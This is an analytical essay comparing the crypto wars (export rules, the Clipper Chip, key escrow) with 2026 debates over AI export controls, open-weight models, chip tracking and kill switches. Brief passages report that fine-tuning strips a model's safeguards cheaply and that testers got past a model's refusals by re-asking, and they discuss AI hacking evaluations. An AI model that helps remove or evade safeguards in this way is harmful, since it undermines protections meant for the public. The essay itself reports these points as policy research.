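Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would usually not help those challenging export controls on model weights. He wrote his 2024 essay, to which Muffett responded "Poppycock", in reply to civil-society groups and academics who had warned the Commerce Department that courts might strike down such controls.

He starts by pointing out that *Bernstein* was narrower than people remember. The judges held that a piece of writing can be speech even though it is code, not that code is speech. They expressly left object code out of their ruling, and he thinks model weights are more like object code, because an expert who looked through them would learn almost nothing about what the model does.

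Rozenshtein argues that model weights aren't speech merely because people can learn about the model from them. He uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing over a new padlock for someone to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If teaching people something were enough, robbing a bank would be protected because it shows people how to rob a bank.

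Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them for other engineers to read. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from publishing a finished model than stop a researcher from publishing the method for making one.

The most promising reply is about users rather than weights. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, argues that a person using a language model is both speaker and listener, so a law about how people use one is a law about expression. Rozenshtein had already accepted part of this, agreeing that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, since players have rights too. But he thought this gave people little claim to the weights, because most of them use hosted models. The June directive weakens that answer because the government has now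 cut off a hosted model as well. Someone who can neither download a model nor use it on a server has a better complaint than someone who merely prefers to download it.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wants lawyers to look for good test cases and thinks it should matter a lot that these are *language* models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that courts would go so far and warns that winning could backfire, because a government that could not control what people did with a powerful model would try to stop companies from training one.

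A court might accept the speech argument and still uphold the control. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could survive a First Amendment challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The June directive, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", would do badly on that test. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The speech argument is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, and it supports fair procedures more than it supports having no controls.

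### Who loses access, and who is safer

The June directive cut off law-abiding people, including Anthropic's foreign researchers, who lost access to the models they worked on, and security teams in allied countries. But it also made Fable 5 unavailable to criminals for 18 days, which contradicts the claim that such controls affect *only* the law-abiding.

The claim was nearly true of encryption because criminals and foreign governments could get equally good encryption elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests are right, other AI models could likewise find the flaws in Amazon's report. One of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese family of open-weight models that Lutnick could not switch off by sending a letter. But officials believed that no other model yet matched the full abilities of Mythos 5, so a control might gain the few months' delay that Kapoor and Narayanan think possible.

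A control on American open-weight models alone would be harder to defend. Just Security argues that shutting them down would send the world's users to Chinese models, much as the old encryption rules sent customers to foreign makers of DES.

The claim that wide use makes everyone safer fits AI less well than encryption. Encryption helps criminals hide, but it doesn't help them read other people's messages, so each new user gains protection with little direct harm to the others. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Moussouris is right that defenders need such models, and much of the case for open release depends on that. Mowshowitz objects that giving both sides the same model on the same day is the bad outcome, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. He wants defenders to have a better model first. A developer can arrange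 that by hosting the model, as Anthropic was doing with Mythos 5, but not by publishing the weights, which both sides then get at once.

### Why encryption escaped

Leicht thinks the crypto wars are a poor guide because encryption was an exception. Modern states have usually managed to take control of powerful technologies, from missiles to supercomputers, but encryption was too hard to contain. AI, by contrast, depends on large data centres, enormous sums from nervous investors, and the government's goodwill. Officials may not even need a law to control it. OpenAI delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 that June because the administration asked it to. By October, the government still had not published its framework for the arrangement, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling a "de facto" licensing system.

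Leicht adds that AI could help a government keep control of AI, because the government could use the best models to watch for rivals and monitor who is using advanced chips. Encryption differs in this respect, since nobody could use it to stop other people from encrypting.

He expects open-weight models to have a harder time than hosted ones. Officials accepted Fable 5 because of its classifiers, but anyone with a model's weights can run it without them. By September the Treasury secretary was saying that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table", while Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations had signed a letter against broad limits on open models. An August article in Tech Policy Press took a position in between, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

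Leicht is right about training. Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, but nobody trains a leading model alone. Leicht is less convincing about copying, because finished weights are as hard to contain as PGP was.

His account also overstates how hard encryption was to control. Netscape obeyed the 40-bit limit for years because it had offices, customers and a lot to lose. Anthropic is in the same position, and in June it obeyed within hours. The encryption companies eventually got their limits lifted because the rules were costing them sales to foreign competitors, and American AI companies can make that argument too. Anthropic got its limits lifted in only 18 days, but by then it had promised officials an early look at its strongest models. Leicht expects more episodes like this, in which the government overreaches, then gives up most of the control it took but keeps a little.

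## Key escrow and the argument against backdoors

While the export rules were still in force, the American government also tried to offer everyone strong encryption and keep its own access to what they encrypted. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an algorithm that the National Security Agency had designed and kept secret. The keys were 80 bits long, so an attacker would have had to try about a trillion times as many keys as for an export browser, which used 40-bit keys. Manufacturers would also be able to sell Clipper phones abroad. In return, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow.

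### How the Clipper Chip worked

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent key. The plan was to split the key in two and give one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury. To rebuild the key, someone had to compare the parts bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. The parts 0110 and 1011, for example, make the key 1101. One part alone was useless, because a person who held only 0110 could not rule out any of the sixteen possible four-bit keys.

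At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new key for that call. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, the call's key encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip checked the checksum before it would work. Police with a wiretap order could read the serial number, get the two parts of the permanent key from the two agencies, recover the call's key and listen.

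In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs, found a way round this. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a block of random numbers had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze tested a card that used the same escrow system and could try one block every 38 milliseconds, so finding a fake that passed took about 42 minutes on average. That was too long to wait before a phone call but not before sending a file. The sender would then have the government's own strong encryption, and the police couldn't use the fake block to recover the key. The flaw didn't help anyone eavesdrop on honest users.

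The chip also sold poorly. AT&T offered it in a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000, and the main buyer was the government. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held, and people with something to hide could use PGP for free. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The government had abandoned it by 1996, although officials went on proposing other kinds of escrow for a few years.

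Some of the Clipper chip's opponents in Congress would have accepted a compromise. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier went to Washington to argue for strong encryption, Representative Ed Markey was one of his group's best allies. Schneier recalls in *Entries Tagged "crypto wars"* that Markey opposed the chip but still wanted the group to reach a deal with the FBI, which startled experts who had thought having the right answer was enough.

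### Keys under doormats

The dispute returned when Apple and others began encrypting phones and messages in ways they could not undo themselves. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze and Schneier, made the general case against building in access for the authorities. Eleven of the 15 had written a similar report in 1997.

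"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) makes three main technical arguments against guaranteeing law enforcement access to encrypted communications. First, access conflicts with the good practice of deleting each message key after use, which stops a thief who breaks in later from reading old messages. Someone would have to keep those keys, or a master key that does the same job. Second, access adds complexity, and each new feature can interact with others to create flaws that are hard to find, especially if the access has to be secret from the user. Third, access concentrates secrets, so whoever holds the keys to millions of conversations becomes a target for intelligence services around the world.

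Intruders had already exploited wiretapping systems. In 2004 and 2005, they used the wiretap functions built into Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Since the report, Chinese state hackers have broken into American phone companies and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how often such systems fail.

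Backdoors also raise the problem of who counts as authorised. A company that builds access for the FBI will find it hard to refuse the same access to China. A 2026 law article whose abstract Schneier posted calls a version of this "the least trusted country problem".

Officials reply that engineers have not tried hard enough. Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency, said in 2024 that clever people could design secure products that allowed lawful access. Since 2018, Australia has been able to order companies to build such access, but Schneier wrote in 2024 that, as far as anyone could tell, it had never used the power. If so, Australia has not yet tested Burgess's claim.

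The argument against backdoors is mainly that letting a third party in requires adding a way past the protection in every copy of the product, and anyone who obtains it can do whatever the third party could.

### Four things called a backdoor

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called in the American chip company Nvidia. A report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) says the regulator claimed that American experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips. Nvidia's chief security officer denied this in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He also warned American policymakers who wanted such controls that Clipper had already shown that built-in access was a mistake.

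His history is slightly inaccurate. He writes that researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with it, but the flaw that Blaze made famous let users evade police surveillance. That flaw is better evidence that people will evade a control than that a control endangers them.

He also treats backdoors and kill switches as a single problem. People use "backdoor" for at least four mechanisms, and the argument from encryption fits some of them much better than others.

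| Mechanism | What an attacker who took it over could do | Is the determining relation present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading private data | Read everyone's data, perhaps unnoticed | Yes |
| Disabling a device remotely | Stop many devices at once | Mostly |
| Reporting a location | Learn roughly where a chip is, or fake its position | Only slightly |
| A provider halting its own model | Cause an outage for that provider's customers | No |

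The argument against backdoors applies fully to any rule requiring chips or models to send users' private data to the authorities. A government would hardly need such a rule for a hosted model, though, because the provider's servers have to process the user's words in readable form. A court can order the provider to hand over whatever it has kept, as courts have long done with email.

A remote shutdown concentrates power in a secret command, though it doesn't reveal anything. Nvidia points out that its chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike mistakenly released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. But the same case counts against Nvidia's claim that such controls are always a bad idea, because people already let software companies push code that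 can disable millions of machines. They accept that risk because they need the updates, so a kill switch would have to offer a benefit worth a similar risk.

A location report gives an attacker much less. Someone who broke into the system might learn that a data centre in Malaysia has a thousand Nvidia chips, but people nearby could probably already guess that from its power lines.

A provider that halts its own hosted model is switching off its own servers, which adds no new way into the system and so doesn't weaken security. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive this way. Customers may still have good reasons to object to such a shutdown.

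### Tracking chips

American law restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by buying the chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to check where the chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements from the companies involved, or signals from the chips. None of these would turn a chip off.

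A server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a challenge and timing the answer. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the answer arrives t milliseconds after the challenge is sent, the signal has travelled both ways, so the chip can be at most 100t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it but not speed it up.

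For location checks to work, each chip needs its own secret key to sign its answers. A smuggler who extracted the key could answer from a legal address while the chip was in China. This risk is the part of the argument against encryption backdoors that still applies, but a stolen key would only allow a false report about one chip.

Supporters of tracking can point out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Officials cannot visit every data centre in Asia, and a control that nobody checks mostly burdens honest exporters. Unlike a telephone buyer in 1993, a data-centre company expects audits and can agree to the check when it buys the chips. Tracking might even allow more exports, because officials could license sales to countries they now distrust. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification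 for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that tracking is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

The first argument against tracking is that a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet. The exporter then knows that something is wrong, but the chip still works, just as a phone with one of Blaze's fake blocks still encrypted the call. The obvious next step is to make chips stop working unless they report in, but that would be a remote shutdown, and much of the argument against encryption backdoors applies to it. Tracking also reduces buyers' trust. China's regulator accused Nvidia of building in such features even though the company said it had none, and buyers will worry more if the law requires one of them. Nor does tracking stop Chinese companies from renting chips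 legally installed abroad.

On balance, the Clipper comparison is a weak objection to location checks and a fairly good one to remote shutdown. A legislator who accepts this could support location checks and ban remote shutdown in the same law.

Nvidia itself has largely come to accept location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's staff had told him privately that of course they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", businesses that rent out its chips, would have to use its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software works from server data and signal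 delays. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in government audits. In 2025 Nvidia had defended "find my phone" features because they were optional and under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence still runs with the customer's knowledge, but it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds.

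The Act was close to passing in early December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The plan needed no further approval, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Leaders had not yet released the final text.

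Some people who want tracking think the Act is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version that a House committee passed in March, though Rehman admits to having no legal experience. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also let "periodic" inspections count as a security mechanism, and Rehman objects that a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move its chips first.

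### The Pentagon and Claude's guardrails

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose their targets without human judgement. The Pentagon replied that law and policy already prohibited those uses, so the contract didn't need to mention them. It threatened to cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

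In *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, the technology entrepreneur Matt Galligan compares the demand to one for an encryption backdoor. He argues that if a version of Claude without those limits existed, even one built only for the Pentagon, others could copy it, steal it or demand it for themselves. He concedes that the military has a real problem if a model refuses an order in an emergency, but he thinks showing that the limits are negotiable is worse.

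The determining relation is mostly missing here. Every Clipper chip contained the backdoor, whereas a special Claude for the Pentagon would leave everyone else's Claude unchanged. A thief who stole it would have a dangerous tool but could not use it to read other customers' conversations. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights well, but it already exists, because developers keep less restricted versions for testing and for trusted customers, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5. Much of the dispute was also about the wording of a contract, which doesn't change the software. Galligan answers that the software will change the first time Claude refuses something the contract allows.

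He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since encryption either works or doesn't, while people can talk a model out of its limits. He thinks this difference makes exceptions more dangerous for models, because they will multiply faster. It could equally make exceptions matter less, because a single exception to encryption ruins a complete guarantee, and Claude's guardrails were never a complete guarantee.

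His better argument is political. If one government gets an exception by threatening a company, others may try the same, much as they would with access to encrypted messages. Whether they do depends on how governments and companies bargain, not on the mathematics of encryption.

### Coin Center and the weakened tool

In *America Should Out-Open China*, Coin Center, a Washington group that defends cryptocurrency, draws a different lesson from Clipper. It points out that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption the government could open, so it calls rules that weaken only the defenders' tools "friendly fire". Its example is Hugging Face, whose investigators had to turn to an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to help.

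Even if nobody steals a key, this part of the comparison holds when attackers have an alternative that is about as good and the rule still binds defenders. Both conditions were true of Clipper, and both may be true of AI wherever open-weight models have nearly caught up with hosted ones. But the provider of a hosted model can check who its customers are and loosen restrictions for known defenders, so that it no longer blocks investigators. Clipper had no such remedy, because the chip's purpose was to give the government access.

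Coin Center accepts that open models will help criminals as well as dissidents, and would rather punish bad conduct than control everyone's tools in advance. That policy is reasonable for proportional harm such as fraud, but much harder to defend for threshold harm such as a pandemic, because prosecution would come too late.

The group also objects to kill switches, its term for a company's or government's power to cut off a hosted model. It cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to play down foreign worries about the switches. Those worries are reasonable after the June directive, but they concern dependence on a supplier that Washington can give orders to. A foreign company can reduce that dependence by running an open-weight model itself or keeping a second supplier in another country.

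## Open-source software

A company that runs an open-weight model so that the US government can't cut off its access is following advice people used to give about Linux. When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open AI would replace closed models just as Linux had outperformed and replaced many closed versions of Unix. He also drew on the history of software to argue that open models would be safer. Six months later, Muffett used the same history in an essay to argue that guarding weights was pointless.

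Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, examined Zuckerberg's comparison and concluded that some, but not all, of the history of open-source software would probably carry over to AI. Knowing why openness worked for code helps show which parts.

### Why openness worked for code

Suppose a programmer at Intel finds that Linux runs slowly on a new chip. She can read the source code, which other programmers wrote for people to follow, and find the lines responsible. She changes them, rebuilds the system on an ordinary computer and checks that it runs faster. Then she sends the change to the maintainers, who review it in public and merge it. Everyone who installs the next update gets the improvement, including Intel's rival AMD, which also contributes changes. The licence requires any company that distributes a modified version of Linux to share the modified source.

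Linux therefore had source code that people could read and easily modify, many reviewers, patches that reached users, and a licence that kept improvements shared. The licence is the least essential of these. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) points out that permissive licences such as MIT and Apache require little more than credit for the original project, and many successful projects use them.

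### Checking open weights

Nobody can read model weights the way the Intel programmer reads Linux, which is also why Rozenshtein doubts that weights are speech. If a program misspells a word, someone can search the source code for the misspelling. In their 2024 article, Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The overuse may come from Nigerian English in the training data, but an outsider who has only the weights can do little more than guess at the cause.

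Outsiders can still review an open-weight model by testing it. They can ask it thousands of questions, look for biased or dangerous answers, and study its internal activity, which users of a hosted model can't see. So open weights attract many reviewers, but they are better at finding faults than at explaining them.

Patches work much less well for open-weight models than for open-source software. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama to stop it misreading doses can't send Meta the fix the way Intel sends patches to the Linux maintainers. The fix is a set of small changes to a great many weights, and Meta couldn't tell by looking at them what else they would affect. When Meta releases its next model, the hospital has to redo the fine-tuning.

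Fine-tuning an open model can cost very little, and people have removed a model's safeguards for less than $200. Retraining one from scratch is harder. Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates cost about $6 million, and Meta didn't release the training data. Apple could build Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from other people's open-source code, but according to Nobel and colleagues, nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. They conclude that open weights don't allow a true "fork", an independent project that develops in its own direction.

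That is slightly too strong, because in January 2025 DeepSeek trained versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own model R1, which made them much better at mathematics. But DeepSeek already had a leading model for them to learn from. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats this limit as reassuring, because people who download a model can use it but can't become a frontier laboratory. This difference from Linux weakens the argument that open models will overtake closed ones, but it strengthens the argument that releasing them is safe.

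Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission and bans a list of uses, but it does not oblige anyone to share improvements. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows almost anything, including distillation.

People could reasonably call a program open or closed because its source code is the only component that matters. *Untangling AI Openness* divides an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open.

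| Component | What people usually get with an open-weight model |
| --- | --- |
| Compute | Nothing; they buy or rent chips |
| Data | Little or nothing |
| Source code | Code for running the model, but often not for training it |
| Weights | All of them, sometimes with limits on use |
| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Freedom to write their own |
| Controls and records | Some documentation, and filters they can remove |
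| Application | Freedom to build their own or use an open one |
| Human expertise | Published papers, but not the developer's staff |

One closed component can limit what people do with an open one. A biomedical start-up may have a model's weights and still depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the computers to run it. Google gave away Android, its phone operating system. This brought in app makers and customers but didn't make it much easier for anyone to compete with Google in that market.

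### What counts as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative maintains the definition of open-source software that most programmers accept. The Llama 3.2 licence broke it in several ways. The rule about 700 million users discriminates between users, the list of banned uses discriminates between purposes, and the terms change when someone builds the model into certain products. Meta could have fixed these problems by rewriting the licence. But the definition also requires source in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, which for a model includes the training data.

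In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition of open-source AI. It requires the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Schneier thought this far too weak, because it lets developers keep training data secret. Many developers don't meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the information about data that the OSI requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that such disclosure is possible by publishing the weights, data and training code of a national model.

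The dispute matters because a company that calls its model open source gets some of the trust that Linux earned. Critics call this "openwashing". Nobel and colleagues prefer to ask which components are open, how open they are and what purpose that serves. For example, a safety researcher may need the weights, while someone investigating whether a self-driving car was trained on enough examples of wheelchairs at night needs the training data.

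### Disclosure and repair

Zuckerberg's claim about safety rests on a saying from the open-source movement, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Its record in software is mixed. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypted much of the web's traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years, but hardly anyone had read it, and the project had only one full-time developer. The repair went well, though. The maintainers published a fix when they announced the flaw, and most large websites installed it within days.

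AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that this need not be true of AI research. Publication helps defenders only if a fix exists and reaches the people at risk. It does less harm when attackers would have found the same thing anyway.

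Publishing a flaw is riskier when repair is slow, as it is with door locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, described how someone with the key to one office could work out the master key for the whole building, using a file and a few blank keys. Some burglars and locksmiths already knew the trick, so owners benefited from hearing about it. But locks can't be updated remotely, so each owner had to pay to replace them, and the published instructions worked on every old lock until then.

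When someone publishes a flaw in a program, its maintainers learn what to fix. Publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws instead gives everyone a tool for finding them in other people's programs, each of which needs its own repair.

By late 2026, fixing flaws was harder than finding them, even in software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, which Infosecurity Magazine published in November, describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. That figure may be unfair to the maintainers, since some of the reports were probably recent, but a model can find flaws faster than people can confirm them, write patches and get users to install them. Openness solved a shortage of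 people looking for bugs, but it does less to relieve a shortage of people fixing them, unless AI takes over much of that work too.

Two AI developers recently reasoned as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend when they found flaws in cryptography. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Those standards therefore provide a fix, but most of the world has not installed it. Both companies rescheduled their own switch to the newer standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

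Cryptographers normally publish attacks. If these stay secret, a bank that nobody has briefed can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Secrecy may not last long either, because if two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third can too. Withholding the methods makes sense as a way to gain time for repairs, but it does little good if people don't use the time.

### Marginal risk

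Whether to release a model depends partly on what criminals can do without it. Kapoor and Bommasani's group proposed in 2024 that anyone who warns about open models should work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
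5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. For example, a study might show that an open model gives accurate facts about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same facts are on Wikipedia. The incomplete studies had not shown an added risk, but this didn't prove that the models were safe.

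The group then worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers and other free tools, the group knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for such searches, and defenders could use the same models with better access to the systems. It judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open image models let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose, on a phone. The group saw no feasible way to withdraw the models, and thought that action against versions made specially to produce such images, and against the sites that spread them, had a better chance of working.

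For the first result, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The last two assumptions now look doubtful. Defenders still get the best tools first, as when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations. But the backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that investment has not kept up. And when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

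So people can no longer cite the 2024 finding as evidence that open models add little risk in cybersecurity. They can still use the six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models and defences improved.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose that 1% of would-be attackers succeed with a search engine alone, and that each of ten successive open models raises the figure by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added only one point compared with the day before, yet the rate has risen from 1% to 11%. Comparing each release with a world without open models would show the full increase, but it would attribute all ten points to the tenth developer. A developer can also compare its release with a hosted model, and the added risk is then smaller if criminals can easily get past the hosted model's safeguards.

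Kapoor and colleagues say the framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits, and it can't include harms that nobody has thought of.

### Kimi K3 and the gap

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did more than any other model to reopen the argument in 2026. After its launch on 16 July, it topped a public leaderboard for web programming, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that it added to a sell-off in technology shares. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early scores might overstate how reliably it did real work. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot then published the weights along with a technical report, some of the code that makes the model run fast, and tools for running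 agents at scale.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters by Moonshot's count, and DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Few people can therefore run Kimi K3 at home, although anyone may download it.

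How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what is being compared and when.

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

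Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because the count continues until a better open model appears. Amazon Ergo, an American open model, was 177 days behind on the same date. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days earlier, so Ergo had apparently just caught up with that model.

The longer lags in hacking matter more for safety. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and got about as far into the network as a closed model from November 2025. In most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. No one was defending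 the simulated network, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the developers' safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again. A long attempt on the network cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3, that is at the long end of AISI's range. Barry and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened. But AISI had warned that it could not predict from its own result whether open models would match the jumps of April.

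AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. On that view, withholding the cryptographic methods gives defenders a little more time than usual, because the lags in the table are measured from public models and the models that found the weaknesses are not public.

### What openness still offers

Open models are useful to people whom closed models serve badly, even if they never overtake the closed ones. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that lets the communities who supplied the recordings keep control of them. In East Africa, a model small enough to run on a phone diagnoses disease in cassava plants from a photo of a leaf, even where there is no signal. A company would have little reason to offer either service, and a hosted model couldn't diagnose the plants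 without a signal.

Openness also holds down prices. According to Mozilla's count in September, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. On one widely used index, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. A start-up can therefore build on an open model and compete with companies that charge for every request, though it still has to pay for computing power.

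The benefits to researchers are harder to replace. Researchers need the weights to study what goes on inside a model. They also need the model to stay available, because they can't repeat an experiment on one that its provider has retired. Some need a model without safeguards, for example to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety work.

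Having a copy of a model also gives users independence, because nobody can withdraw it, raise its price or change how it behaves overnight. This advantage stopped being theoretical after the June directive, and Hugging Face's investigators relied on it in July. Astral Codex Ten compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it to serfs. This slightly overstates the owners' independence, since they can keep the model they have but depend on Moonshot or Amazon for a better one. They still have a large advantage over customers of a hosted model because they can switch supplier more easily.

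The essay accepts that criminals will misuse open models, but argues that its author's allies in AI safety should not use up their influence pushing for a ban now. It expects the first serious attack to be limited and governments to react quickly afterwards. That expectation is reasonable for proportional harm, such as most hacking, but less so for threshold harm, such as an engineered pandemic. The essay responds that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first. It concedes, however, that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one. A ban passed after the first serious attack would stop only new releases.

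No large company openly leads the opposition to open weights. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the industry letter in favour of them. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's support may soon exclude the best ones.

### From Meta's Linux to European law

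Zuckerberg predicted in 2024 that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry. Two years later, the leading open models come mostly from China, and the leading models overall are closed. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta thus moved from a general commitment to deciding model by model, although it still signed the letter against broad limits on open weights.

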